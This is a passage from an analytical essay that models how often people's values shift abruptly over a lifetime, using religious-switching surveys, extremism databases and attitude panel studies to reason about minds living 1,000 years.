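The rate of abrupt value shifts may keep falling throughout life, more and more slowly, without ever leveling off. The rates calculated from Pew's survey fit this pattern, and the Dutch church data include too few late departures to rule it out.

A group's rate can fall for two reasons. One is duration dependence, in which each person becomes less likely to leave a commitment the longer they hold it. The other is sorting, in which each person's rate stays the same, but changeable people leave early and steadier people remain. The two can produce the same figures for a group, but they have different implications for a single mind that lives for 1,000 years.

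### Cumulative inertia

The sociologist McGinnis gave the classic statement of duration dependence in *A Stochastic Model of Social Mobility* (1968), which studied how people move between places and social positions. Earlier models assumed that only a person's current position affects where they go next, as in the biologists' model of limb loss. When researchers compared such models with data, more people stayed put than the models predicted. McGinnis thought the assumption was also unreasonable for long-held ideological positions.

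He replaced it with an "axiom of cumulative inertia", under which the chance of staying in a position rises with the time already spent there. He reasoned that people's ties to a position hold them in it and normally strengthen with time. In his model, the time a person has spent in a position is counted from zero after each move. Someone who converts after thirty years in a faith therefore has a newcomer's high rate of leaving the new one.

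McGinnis ran computer simulations with five positions, some easier to leave than others. When the chance of leaving halved with each period spent in a position, the simulated people tended to get stuck early. At the end, the hardest position to leave held 78 percent of those who had started there and 22 percent of those who had started in the easiest one to leave. When the chance fell by only 5 percent each period, the two figures were 57 and 54 percent, so the starting position hardly mattered. For a long-lived mind, the speed of the decline would likewise affect how strongly its final values depend on its original ones.

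The early evidence came from migration. McGinnis cited studies of 1,700 high school students in Seattle, 5,000 people in the Dutch population register and 1,640 men in Monterrey, Mexico. All three supported the axiom that the longer people have lived somewhere, the less likely they are to leave. In the Dutch study, the size of the effect depended on age. But moving house is not a change of values, and McGinnis conceded that lasting differences between people might also explain the results.

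### A rate that halves when time doubles

A simple formula for duration dependence makes the rate inversely proportional to the time t that a person has held a commitment:

h(t) = k/t

The constant k sets the overall level of risk. The formula gives an infinite rate at time zero, so the calculation has to start at some later time, t₀. The area under k/t between t₀ and t is k times the natural logarithm of t/t₀, and the survival probability follows from the usual formula:

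H(t) = k × ln(t/t₀)

S(t) = exp(−k × ln(t/t₀)) = (t₀/t)^k

The share of unchanged minds therefore falls as a power of time, much more slowly than the exponential fall at a constant rate. Each doubling of time carries the same risk, so a mind still unchanged at year 10 is as likely to change by year 20 as one still unchanged at year 500 is to change by year 1,000.

Pew's figures give a rough value for k. If risk begins at age 13, someone aged about 40 has been at risk for 27 years, and multiplying 27 by the estimated yearly rate of 0.4 percent gives 0.108. For someone aged about 65, the same calculation uses 52 years and a rate of 0.2 percent, and gives 0.104. Both results suggest a k of about 0.1, which would mean that about 7 percent of the remaining minds change with each doubling of time. The formula fits younger people less well, giving a yearly rate of roughly 1 percent at about age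 24, compared with 1.6 percent from the Pew figures. Many other curves would also fit the points at ages 40 and 65.

A falling rate produces the Lindy effect: the longer something has lasted, the longer it tends to last in future. A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that any steadily declining hazard rate has this result. Under the k/t formula, if k is 1, the median remaining time always equals the time already elapsed, so a faith held for 30 years has an even chance of lasting another 30.

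For other values of k, the median remaining time is 2^(1/k) − 1 times the elapsed time. If k is 0.1, the multiple is 1,023, so a commitment held for 30 years would have an even chance of lasting another 30,000 years or so. The average remaining time is infinite for any k of 1 or less. Ord warns that such averages depend entirely on durations far longer than any observed, and that the Lindy effect may hold only within a limited range. But under k/t the total risk grows without limit, so every mind would eventually change.

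### When the changeable leave first

Sorting can produce a similar decline without anyone becoming steadier. Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy introduced the "mover–stayer" model in 1955 to describe how American workers change jobs. It divides a population into people who might move and people who never do.

Suppose that 30 percent of people have a 10 percent chance each year of an abrupt value shift and the other 70 percent have none. The table shows how many people in a group of 1,000 have not yet changed.

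| Year | Movers who have not yet changed | Stayers | Group's yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 105 | 700 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 36 | 700 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 13 | 700 | 0.2% |

The group's rate starts at 3 percent because 30 percent of its members have a 10 percent chance of changing each year. Thirty years later it has fallen to about 0.2 percent, close to the residual rate in the surveys, although every remaining mover still has the same 10 percent chance. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that people become less likely to change as they age.

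Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, warn against this kind of inference. For example, released prisoners' rate of reoffending declines with time since release, but the prisoners may belong to two groups, the "reformed" and the "incorrigible", each with a constant rate. If 80 percent have a yearly rate of 6 percent and the rest have a rate of 1 percent, the average among those who have not yet reoffended starts at 5 percent and falls towards 1 percent as the high-risk people reoffend and leave the group.

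In this version the average levels off, because even the steadiest people have some risk. Ord points out more generally that if everyone's rate is above some minimum, the Lindy effect eventually fades and survival becomes exponential again. For the group's rate to keep falling towards zero through sorting alone, some people must have rates at or arbitrarily close to zero.

A simple identity connects a group's rate to the rates of its members:

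change in the group's rate = average change in members' own rates − variance of their rates

Among people who have not yet changed, the variance in rates can't be negative, so the group's rate falls at least as fast as their own rates do on average. A group curve can therefore overstate how much people settle down but can't understate it.

*Rescheduled, not redefined*, a 2026 paper on mortality in old age, notes that sorting can make a group's rate fall even while every member's rate rises.

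 The same could be true of values, with people growing less steady as the group appears to settle.

### When everyone has a different rate

Real people probably don't fall into two neat classes. A common alternative lets their constant rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. It needs two numbers: the average starting rate, m, and a measure of inequality, θ, which is the variance of the rates divided by the square of their average. The share of people with rate λ is proportional to:

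λ^(1/θ − 1) × exp(−λ/(θm))

A person with rate λ has a chance exp(−λt) of being unchanged at time t. Multiplying the two expressions gives the distribution of rates among the people who remain. It is another gamma distribution with the same θ, but its average, which is also the group's hazard rate, is lower:

h(t) = m/(1 + θmt)

The area under this curve is (1/θ) × ln(1 + θmt), so the survival probability is:

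S(t) = (1 + θmt)^(−1/θ)

This is again a power of time. After long periods the group's rate approaches k/t, where k is 1/θ, so Pew's k of about 0.1 gives a θ of about 10. If the average starting rate is 3 percent a year, half of people start below 0.02 percent and about one in twelve start above 10 percent.

The next table compares this gamma model with the mover–stayer example, which also starts at 3 percent.

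| Year | Mover–stayer: yearly rate | Mover–stayer: unchanged | Gamma: yearly rate | Gamma: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 80% | 0.75% | 87% |
| 30 | 0.18% | 71% | 0.30% | 79% |
| 60 | 0.008% | 70% | 0.16% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 70% | 0.10% | 71% |

At year 30, the two rates are too close to distinguish using the Dutch data. By year 100, the gamma rate is hundreds of times higher. Whether sorting alone effectively ends the risk therefore depends on how many people have low but nonzero rates.

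Duration dependence can also produce exactly the same curve as the gamma model. If everyone is identical and each person's rate after t years is 0.1/(t + 3.33), the rate starts at 3 percent, falls to 0.3 percent by year 30 and matches the gamma model's group rate in every year. No survey of when people first change, however large, could distinguish the two. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for the falling death rate in childhood. Its model explains the fall by sorting, but a real decline in each child's risk could explain it equally well.

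Ord describes a further mechanism, which he credits to the writer Nassim Taleb. Everyone starts with the same robustness, which then rises and falls at random, and the end comes when it drops below a threshold. If values worked this way, a person's attachment to a faith would fluctuate, and they would leave the faith when it fell too low. Although attachments are as likely to weaken as to strengthen, the rate at which the remaining believers left would eventually fall as 0.5/t, because those who had stayed a long time would tend to have strong attachments. Those attachments could still weaken later.

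### Choosing a mind or waiting for it to settle

If a mind has gone 30 years without a shift and its group's rate has fallen to 0.3 percent, then under duration dependence its own rate is also 0.3 percent. By the formula above, that rate will fall to about 0.03 percent by year 300, and the mind has an 80 percent chance of reaching that year without a shift.

Under sorting, the mind has its own constant rate, which might be well above or below 0.3 percent. If the rate is exactly 0.3 percent, it will be the same in year 300, and the mind's chance of getting there unchanged is only 44 percent. The average chance across all the minds that remain at year 30 is still 80 percent, because most of them have much lower rates.

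If sorting is the explanation, the choice of person matters most. In the mover–stayer example, someone picked at random at the start has a 30 percent chance of being a mover, but someone who has gone 30 years unchanged has less than a 2 percent chance. The long record is evidence about what the person is like, but living through those years has not made them steadier. Ord calls this an evidential increase in robustness rather than a causal one. A mover would be no steadier after another century, and 100 copies of a mover would all be movers.

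If duration dependence is the explanation, almost anyone will grow steadier with time, and a project could wait for a mind to settle before relying on its judgement. But the mind would settle into whatever it believed, right or wrong. A shift would also be more disruptive than under sorting, because it would return the risk of another shift to its starting level, whereas under sorting the mind's rate would stay the same. With the same formula, a mind that changed at year 500 would have about a 13 percent chance of changing again within ten years, compared with 0.2 percent if it had not changed.

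### People who switch more than once

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to observe more than one change per person. Ord notes that repeated experiments on a single object would show whether its own rate was falling. Researchers could in principle run copies of an emulation from the same starting point through different experiences and record when each changed. For ordinary people, the closest substitute is a history of repeated switching.

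Sorting and duration dependence both predict that people who have switched once will tend to switch again soon, so finding this pattern doesn't distinguish between them. Sorting predicts it because people who switch tend to be changeable, and duration dependence because everyone who switches is new to their commitment. A better test compares people who have all held their present commitment for, say, five years, some after one previous change and others after three. Under pure duration dependence, both groups should leave at the same rate, because only the time since the last change matters, while under sorting those with three previous changes should leave sooner. Researchers would also have to compare people of similar ages, since several changes may fall close together because they all happened in youth.

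People who change religion often do so more than once. Pew Research Center's *Faith in Flux* (2009), based on interviews with 2,867 Americans, estimates that about 53 percent of adults had changed religion at some point, including moves between Protestant denominations. Among the main groups who had left their childhood religion, the share who had changed at least twice ranged from 51 to 70 percent.

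That is more than equal, constant rates would produce. If 47 percent of people have never changed, the cumulative hazard H is 0.76, because exp(−0.76) is 0.47. The chance of exactly one change is H × exp(−H), or about 35 percent. The remaining 18 percent, about a third of those who changed, would have changed at least twice. Older people have had more time to change, and allowing for this raises that share from a third to around 40 percent. Part of the gap may come from small moves, such as from atheist to agnostic, which Pew counted as changes. The totals also can't separate sorting from duration dependence, because they don't include the time between one person's changes.

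*Secular and Liminal* (Lim, MacGregor and Putnam, 2010) used a survey of Americans interviewed in 2006 and again a year later. Of those who gave their religion as "nothing in particular" in 2006, over 30 percent chose something else in 2007, compared with 14 percent of Protestants and 8 percent of Catholics. About as many people moved into "nothing in particular" as out of it, so the group's size barely changed. In a panel that ran from 2010 to 2014, agnostics and people who were "nothing in particular" were four times as likely to switch as Protestants or Catholics, according to Christianity Today's *Plenty of the ‘Nones’ Actually Head Back to Church* (2018).

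With three interviews, researchers can also estimate how many people are disposed to switch. *Religious Ambivalence, Liminality, and the Increase of No Religious Preference* uses this method and finds that about 70 percent of Americans were consistently religious, 10 percent consistently nonreligious and 20 percent "liminal", meaning that they might name a religion in one interview and none in the next.

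This looks much like a population of movers and stayers. If liminal people answered by tossing a coin, anyone who switched between the first two interviews would have a 50 percent chance of switching again at the third. Someone who gave the same answer twice would have only about a 6 percent chance of switching, because most such people are stayers. The pattern is good evidence that people differ in how readily they change their answers, but weaker evidence about abrupt value shifts, since Lim and colleagues argue that liminal people's religious involvement changes little when their answers do.

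The most direct test of the two explanations concerns jobs. In *The Analysis of Inter-Firm Worker Mobility*, Farber (1993) studied more than 14,000 full-time jobs held by young Americans and found that both explanations were very important. Workers who had changed jobs often in the past were much more likely to leave a new job, as sorting predicts. But changes in the year before the job began predicted leaving better than earlier changes did, which would be odd if each worker had a fixed, lifelong rate of leaving jobs.

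If values behave like jobs in this respect, a mind's rate of abrupt change would fall with time, but more slowly than the group's rate. Anyone choosing a person to copy should then look for a long record of stability and give the most weight to its recent years.

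## The view that circumstances set the rate

The rate of abrupt value shifts may depend mostly on where and when people live and what happens to them there. Explanations based on sorting or duration dependence instead make the rate a property of the person. But the same person might keep a faith for life in one country, leave it at twenty in another and leave it at fifty in a third. If so, nobody has a personal rate that could be extrapolated to 1,000 years, and a curve fitted to American or Dutch lives describes only those countries over a few decades.

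### Religious switching in 36 countries

People in some countries are many times more likely to change religion than people in others. *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* (Lesage, Starr and Miner, 2025) compares surveys of nearly 80,000 adults in 36 countries. The table gives some of its results, with the cumulative hazard that would produce each share.

| Country | Adults whose religious identity differs from the one they grew up with | Cumulative hazard |
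|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 50% | 0.69 |
| Netherlands | 36% | 0.45 |
| United States | 28% | 0.33 |
| Brazil | 21% | 0.24 |
| India, Israel, Nigeria, Thailand | 5% or less | 0.05 or less |

The average South Korean adult has faced more than thirteen times the risk of switching religion that the average adult has faced in the four lowest-ranked countries. Some of this gap comes from how the surveys define a switch. Lesage and colleagues counted only moves between world religions, or between a religion and none, which is why the American figure is lower than the 35 percent in Pew's domestic survey. An Israeli who moves from one form of Judaism to another counts as unchanged. The surveys also miss people who left a religion and later returned to it.

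The direction of change also varies by country. For every Italian who grew up without a religion and now has one, more than 28 grew up with a religion and have left it, partly because so few Italians grow up without one. In Hungary, nearly two people have taken up a religion for every one who has left.

National temperament probably can't explain differences this large, because generations within the same country differ by similar amounts. In Colombia, 34 percent of adults under 35 have switched, compared with 14 percent of those aged 50 and over. The younger group's cumulative hazard of switching is nearly three times as high, even though they have had far less time to switch. Unless many older Colombians left their religion and came back, young Colombians now switch at a much higher rate than their elders did at the same age.

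Colombia is an extreme case. Younger adults were more likely than older adults to have switched in only 13 of the 36 countries, and in most of the others the age groups were about equal. In Singapore, 29 percent of both groups had switched. That could mean that people who switch do so young and the rate in youth has stayed the same, or that older Singaporeans switched less in youth and caught up later. Lesage and colleagues point out that their questions can't show when an older person switched.

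### The Netherlands, Ireland and Austria

Dutch people leave their churches more often than they used to. In Need and De Graaf's sample from the early 1990s, about 28 percent of people with religious parents had left. Lesage and colleagues report that 47 percent of Dutch adults who grew up Christian no longer identified as Christian in 2024. The two surveys asked different questions and covered different ages, but if we take their figures at face value, the cumulative hazard nearly doubled in thirty years, from 0.33 to 0.63.

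This could be a period effect, in which people of all ages become more likely to leave, or a generational one, in which each new generation leaves in greater numbers while young. McClendon and Hackett (2014), in *When people shed religious identity in Ireland and Austria*, interpret earlier research on the Netherlands, Britain and the United States as favouring the generational explanation. If they are right, the times affect the Dutch rate mainly among the young.

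McClendon and Hackett tested whether the same is true in two other historically Catholic countries. They used census records from 1971 to 2011 for Ireland and from 1971 to 2001 for Austria. The censuses asked about religion in similar ways, so they could track what share of the people born in a given decade had no religion at each age. To exclude most of the effect of immigration, they counted only people born in the country for Ireland and only citizens for Austria.

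Ireland mostly fitted the youth view. In each generation, the share of people with no religion rose in the late teens and twenties and changed little after the thirties. But between 2002 and 2011, that share rose moderately in every generation born after 1950, including people in their fifties.

In Austria, people kept leaving religion well into middle age. Of those born in the 1940s, 3 percent had no religion in 1971, when they were 22 to 31. By 2001, when they were 52 to 61, nearly 20 percent had none. The share with a religion thus fell from 97 to about 80 percent in thirty years, an average net loss of about 0.64 percent of members a year. That is about three times the residual rate of 0.2 percent estimated from Dutch and American data, although the Austrian figure covers years when some of these people were still in their twenties.

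McClendon and Hackett suggest that a church tax is responsible. Austrian Christians must pay 1 percent of their income to their church, so membership costs more as their earnings rise. In a 2008 survey of Austrians aged 25 to 45, 11 percent of those earning under 1,000 euros a month had no religion, and 22 percent of those earning 2,000 or more. After McClendon and Hackett allowed for education, family situation and city life, the figures were 11 and 18 percent. The link with income was about the same at all ages, as expected if people leave because they earn more and not because they are older.

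This evidence is only suggestive. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that they left the church when their incomes rose, and it excluded everyone over 45. McClendon and Hackett also mention church scandals in the 1990s, a general move away from religion, and the possibility that people with higher incomes have less time for church or less need of it. But all of these explanations concern people's circumstances, and none requires older Austrians to be unusually changeable by nature. A tax could also prompt someone who stopped believing decades ago to resign from the church, in which case the census would record an old change of belief as a new one.

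### The ages of known extremists

Political extremists are often older than converts. The largest American database of them is *Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States* (PIRUS), run by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It includes only people who radicalized in the United States, acted on an extremist ideology, and either were arrested, indicted or killed as a result or had links to a terrorist or violent extremist group.

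In *Radicale Jaren* ("Radical Years", 2026), Rodermond, van de Voorde and colleagues analysed data on the 3,377 people in the database from 1990 to 2023. Their average age at their first known extremist act was 35.2, and the oldest was 87. About 17 percent were 50 or older, compared with 3 percent of the people in Pew's survey who had switched religion.

These counts make older people look more prone to radicalization than they are, because there are so many older people. To correct for this, the table divides the average yearly count for each age group by the number of Americans of that age in 2010, taken from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Profile of General Population and Housing Characteristics*. For example, 871 cases at ages 19 to 25 over 34 years is 25.6 a year, which among 30.2 million people is 0.85 per million a year.

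| Age | Recorded cases, 1990–2023 | Share of all cases | Population in 2010 | Cases per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 | 118 | 3.5% | 21.8 million | 0.16 |
| 19–25 | 871 | 25.8% | 30.2 million | 0.85 |
| 26–35 | 959 | 28.4% | 40.9 million | 0.69 |
| 36–49 | 786 | 23.3% | 59.7 million | 0.39 |
| 50 or older | 574 | 17.0% | 99.0 million | 0.17 |

The age of the other 69 people is unknown. The rate falls about fivefold between the early twenties and the years after fifty. The true fall is probably a little smaller, because the American population has grown older (Howden and Meyer 2011, *Age and Sex Composition*). There were fewer people over fifty in the 1990s than the number used in the table, so their rate was higher than it appears.

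The rate of entry into the database also declines more slowly with age than the rate of religious switching does. Americans aged 36 to 49 enter the database at nearly half the rate of those aged 19 to 25, whereas the estimated rate of religious switching at ages 30 to 49 is a quarter of the rate at 18 to 29.

Rodermond and colleagues also studied 283 people from the Netherlands and Belgium who were convicted of terrorist crimes between 2012 and 2023, or who died committing them. Their average age was 27.5, almost eight years below the American average. About 43 percent were aged 19 to 25, and only 14.5 percent were 36 or older.

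The average age showed no significant trend over time in either database. In the American one, it rose by about 0.05 years per calendar year, or less than two years over the whole period, which could be due to chance. But the averages combine movements that attract people of very different ages, so their stability does not establish that radicalization follows a fixed age curve regardless of world events.

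### Different movements recruit at different ages

Michael Jensen, who leads the PIRUS project, reported these differences in the journal Generations in 2023. The average age at the time of the offence was 37.3 for far-right offenders, 29.8 for far-left offenders and 28.7 for jihadists. Members of far-right anti-government groups were typically in their forties when they first offended.

The type of movement seems to explain most of the gap between the United States and the Low Countries. Where the Dutch and Belgian records give a motive, it is nearly always religious, and mostly jihadist. The average age in those records is 27.5, close to the average of 28.7 for American jihadists.

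The mix of movements can change quickly. Far-right offenders made up 32.2 percent of the people in the database for 2015 and nearly 90 percent for 2021, according to START's *Major update to PIRUS dataset adds 955 U.S. subjects from 2019-2021*. Based on Jensen's averages, that shift alone would raise the average age by about five years. Rodermond and colleagues tested for a straight-line trend over 34 years, which can miss such swings. But the database relies on public sources, so part of the swing may reflect which movements journalists covered.

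The age at which people join a movement can also change. Rodermond and colleagues cite research by Harris-Hogan and Barrelle in which the average age of jihadists fell from 31.4 in 2000–2004 to 23.4 after 2014, when a third of them were teenagers. One proposed reason is that recruitment moved online.

The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is the clearest example of a single event that drew in older people. Prosecutors charged nearly 1,000 people in the next two years, and their average age on the day of the attack was nearly 42. START added to its database only those with known links to extremist groups or movements, because including the rest would have distorted the data. It added 955 people in total for 2019 to 2021.

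The perpetrators in more recent American cases were also mostly well past their teens. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2025) covers 317 terrorism crimes between January 2023 and July 2024. About 70 percent of the perpetrators were 30 or older, and more were over 60 than under 18.

Age still matters in all of this, since the rate per person is much lower after fifty than in the twenties. One way to reconcile age with circumstances is to treat the hazard rate as a product:

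h = a(age) × c(circumstances)

Here a(age) is the same curve for everyone, and c is a multiplier that is high in turbulent conditions and low in quiet ones. If this model were right, circumstances would change how many people radicalize or leave a church, but the rate at fifty would always be the same fraction of the rate at twenty. The data don't fit this well. Austrians kept leaving their churches in middle age while the Irish mostly stopped, and far-right offenders are more than eight years older on average than jihadists. Circumstances seem to affect which ages are at risk as well as the overall rate.

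People also choose some of their circumstances, which weakens the case. Rodermond and colleagues report that friends and relatives draw some people into extremist groups, while others look for a group that suits beliefs they already have. For people who go looking, joining the group is partly a result of the change in values rather than its cause. The same problem affects Jensen's suggestion that older offenders radicalize because they lack a spouse, a career or other ties. Only 36 percent of far-right offenders were married, but START warns that its data contain no comparison group of people who did not radicalize. The comparisons between countries and generations are better evidence, because people have little or no choice about where and when they grow up.

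### How often people radicalize

The American database's 3,377 cases over 34 years also give a rough overall rate of about 0.4 a year per million people aged 14 or over. This is too low, because for the years before 2019 START coded only a random sample of the eligible people it had found. From 2019 onwards it tried to include everyone except most of the Capitol defendants.

The 955 people added for 2019 to 2021 are therefore a better guide. They average 318 a year in a population of 331.4 million, the 2020 total in the Maryland Department of Planning's *2020 Census Age By Sex For Persons In Households*. That is about one a year per million people of all ages, or 1.2 per million people aged 14 or over. Including all the Capitol defendants would roughly double these rates.

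At 1.2 per million a year, a mind would have about a 0.1 percent chance of entering such a database in 1,000 years. The residual rate of religious switching, 0.2 percent a year, is more than 1,500 times higher.

The recorded rate is a minimum, because it leaves out people who never acted on their views or who acted and escaped notice. Rodermond and colleagues note that most people with radical ideas never turn to violence. Nobody knows how many unrecorded cases there are for each recorded one. If there are 100, the true rate is about 0.012 percent a year, and the chance of radicalizing at least once in 1,000 years is 11 percent. If there are 1,000, that chance is 70 percent.

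The comparison between age groups is more reliable than the overall rate, because undercounting affects it only if some ages are undercounted more than others. Teenagers may be, since countries set different ages of criminal responsibility and authorities may deal with a fifteen-year-old extremist in ways that leave no public record.

### Age at the offence and age at the change

All these ages are people's ages when they acted, and their beliefs may have changed much earlier. A man arrested at 52 may have come to accept violence at 25. If long delays are common, people could radicalize as young as they switch religions, and the databases would record the change late.

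Some evidence supports this. Klausen and colleagues, whose work Rodermond and colleagues review, found that the first signs of radicalization usually appear between the ages of 19 and 29. They also found that the risk declines from about age 33, but that finding is specific to Islamist extremism, the movement with the youngest offenders in Jensen's figures. They identified "adult-onset" extremists as well, who radicalized later in life, often after starting a family or a career.

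The delays would have to be very long to reconcile these ages with the youth view. Bringing the American average age of 35.2 down to 22, the median age at which people in Barna's survey changed faith, would require an average delay of 13 years between changing beliefs and first acting on them. Delay could also explain why far-right offenders are older than jihadists only if people on the far right waited more than eight years longer on average.

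For some Capitol defendants, a long delay between accepting illegal methods and using them is hard to believe. The election result they were trying to overturn was only two months old, and Jensen notes that some of them had never been politically organised before. They may have come to accept illegal methods quickly in middle age, accepted them long before but never had an occasion to act, or followed a crowd without any lasting change in their commitments. The records don't show which, so they are much better evidence that circumstances affect when people act than that circumstances affect when people change.

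### A mind that passes through many settings

If circumstances set the rate, a long-lived mind's cumulative hazard is a sum over the settings it passes through. Each setting contributes its own yearly rate multiplied by the years spent there:

H = h₁ × T₁ + h₂ × T₂ + h₃ × T₃ + ...

A short turbulent period can account for most of the risk of an abrupt change in values. Suppose a mind's rate of abrupt change is 0.02 percent a year in quiet conditions. After 1,000 quiet years, its chance of being unchanged is 82 percent. If ten of those years are turbulent, with a rate of 10 percent a year, the chance falls to 30 percent, and those ten years account for more than four-fifths of the risk. An average taken from ordinary human lives can't show how many such years a mind will have, or how turbulent they will be.

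A long record of stability is also weaker evidence of future stability than it is under the other views. Under sorting, 500 unchanged years are evidence that a person is steady, and under duration dependence those years make the person steadier. If circumstances set the rate, the same record shows only that the mind is steady in the conditions it has met so far. For example, Irish people born in the 1950s who gave up religion mostly did so in their youth. The group then changed little for decades, until more of them left between 2002 and 2011.

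If circumstances set the rate, copies of a mind living in the same conditions would tend to change together. Suppose it is equally likely that conditions will carry no risk for 1,000 years or a risk of 0.4 percent a year. A mind then has a 51 percent chance of staying unchanged, because half the time there is no risk. Applying the average rate of 0.2 percent a year to every mind would give only 14 percent. But a thousand copies in the same conditions would either all stay the same or nearly all change, so running more copies would give little protection.

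If a mind's values changed only in response to outside news, running faster would make abrupt changes rarer per subjective year. For an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a brain, the Austrian rate of 0.64 percent per calendar year would become 0.64 percent per 1,000 subjective years. Speed would not lower the rate in this way if the emulation's values changed in response to its own thoughts or to other fast minds.

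Whoever runs a very long-lived mind could choose many of its circumstances, but some would be new to human experience whatever they chose. No one has outlived everyone they knew by 900 years, argued with a copy of themselves that had reached different conclusions, or spent centuries thinking about a single question. Because no one has been observed in these situations, the data put no upper limit on how often values would change abruptly in them.

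## Which recorded changes are real, lasting and sudden

All four views rely on the same evidence, which comes from people who gave different answers in two interviews or told an interviewer that they had changed. Some of these people changed their minds for only a month, some changed over fifteen years, and some moved to a new church without changing any belief. Leaving out these three groups would lower the rates considerably. But surveys also miss real changes, so the true rates could be higher than the recorded ones.

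### Changes that last and answers that scatter

Someone who opposes abortion in one interview and accepts it two years later may have changed for good or may change back by the next interview. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, formalized these possibilities as two models. In the "active updating" model, each answer builds on the one before:

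y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Here y(t) is a person's answer at interview t, and v(t) is the effect of whatever has influenced them since the last interview, such as an argument or a new friend. Each influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so its effect lasts. In the "settled dispositions" model, answers scatter around a baseline, U, that the person formed before the study began:

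y(t) = U + v(t)

The day's news can still push an answer up or down, but the effect is gone by the next interview.

As in Krosnick and Alwin's study of political attitudes, telling the two apart takes three interviews. Suppose a woman answers a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and gives a 2 in the first interview and a 6 in the second. If she is updating, the best guess for her third answer is 6, and the earlier 2 no longer matters. If she has a settled disposition, her two answers are equally good evidence of her baseline, and the best guess is their average, 4. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

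expected y(3) = α + β × [φ × y(2) + (1 − φ) × y(1)]

The weight φ is 0.5 if the first two answers predict the third equally well, as the settled model predicts, and rises towards 1 if the second answer predicts it better. β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and α is a constant.

They applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults three times each between 2006 and 2014. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and they found no evidence of updating on 75 questions.

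One question was whether a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had settled dispositions, about half, or 129, would have repeated their new answer at the third interview by chance, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey therefore see evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample.

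That figure is probably too low, because some of the 129 may have changed for good too. Suppose k people really changed and all of them kept the new answer, while half of the other 257 − k repeated it by chance. Then k + (257 − k)/2 = 147, so k = 37. That is 1.6 percent of the sample in two years, although chance could put the number between about 6 and 68. Even on this count, most of the 257 recorded changes did not last.

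For most questions, Kiley and Vaisey estimate that less than 1 percent of people made a lasting change in two years. They conclude that lasting change is uncommon among adults, but their estimate still allows a yearly rate of up to 0.5 percent, more than twice the residual rate of religious switching, 0.2 percent. The test could easily miss a rate that low. At 0.2 percent a year, nine of the 2,259 people would have changed for good in two years, and the expected number repeating their new answer would rise only from 129 to 133. That number typically varies by about eight by chance. The test also misses any event that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, because α absorbs the shift.

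### Later tests and the effect of age

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the comparison with a method that fits all three answers at once. They analysed the same 183 questions separately in each group of respondents, which gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of these cases, the updating model fitted better in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. This confirms that the earlier result did not depend on one statistical method, but it is not an independent replication. Vaisey and Kiley also point out that neither method can measure how many people are changing.

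Broader data show a similar pattern. In *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley (2021) analyzed 544 questions from ten panel studies and concluded that people's attitudes are stable on average over the long term but often unstable in the short term.

The main challenge comes from studies that follow people for longer. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used six long-running panels and found strong evidence that people keep making lasting changes throughout life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a lot from year to year. The shorter and longer studies are compatible if lasting changes are too rare to notice over four years but add up over decades. The longer studies are the better guide to how a mind that lives 1,000 years would change.

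Religion is one area where change tends to last. Half of the cases about religious behaviour, such as churchgoing, favoured the updating model. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people who start attending a church make friends there who help them keep going. Circumstances also mattered, since all six questions about gay rights showed updating at a time when leading politicians were changing their own positions.

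Age made less difference than the youth view would predict. Of the 108 questions with some evidence of updating, 86 showed no consistent difference between younger and older adults. On 14 of the other 22, younger people fairly consistently updated more. After age 30, for example, people showed no lasting change in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, or thought that others could be trusted. Older people updated more on the remaining eight, including how often they took part in religious activities and whether ageing parents should live with their children, a question younger people may not yet have had to consider. The youngest respondents were 18, so the survey could not detect opinions that settle before then.

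### Drifting away and sudden conversion

Many people who leave a religion do so gradually. In the 2025 survey by Alper and colleagues, 38 percent of Americans who had left their childhood religion said that gradually drifting away was an extremely or very important reason for leaving, as did 42 percent of those who now had no religion. By contrast, 48 percent of those who had joined another religion said that feeling called to a new faith was an important reason.

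The share who drifted depends heavily on how the question is asked. In Pew Research Center's 2009 report, which used a yes-or-no question, more than seven in ten former Catholics and Protestants with no religion said they had drifted away. In 2025, 40 percent of former Protestants called drifting a very or extremely important reason for leaving, 26 percent called it somewhat important, and 34 percent gave it little or no importance. In the 2009 report, only about one in ten former Catholics and Protestants with no religion remembered having very strong faith just before they left.

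If the only sudden changes were among the 34 percent who dismissed drifting, and the same share applied to late switchers, the residual rate would fall from 0.2 percent a year to about 0.07 percent. That estimate may be too strict, because a change counts as abrupt if it is quick compared with a lifetime. Five years of drifting away is about 6 percent of an eighty-year life but 0.5 percent of a 1,000-year one, so much of what looks gradual to a person would be abrupt for a long-lived mind.

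The best-known research on sudden change is by two American psychologists, Miller and C'de Baca. Their book *Quantum Change* describes people whose lives changed unexpectedly, as if by "a bolt from the blue". Such a change may take a minute, an hour or a few days, according to an account in Spirituality & Health (2012). It may coincide with an important event, but the event doesn't explain it. Some people feel that something greater than themselves is acting on them. The University of New Mexico's *Leaving 'bah humbug' behind* (2022) reports that participants' values changed, and that both men and women moved away from those stereotypical of their sex. When Miller followed up with the participants ten years later, the changes had not reversed.

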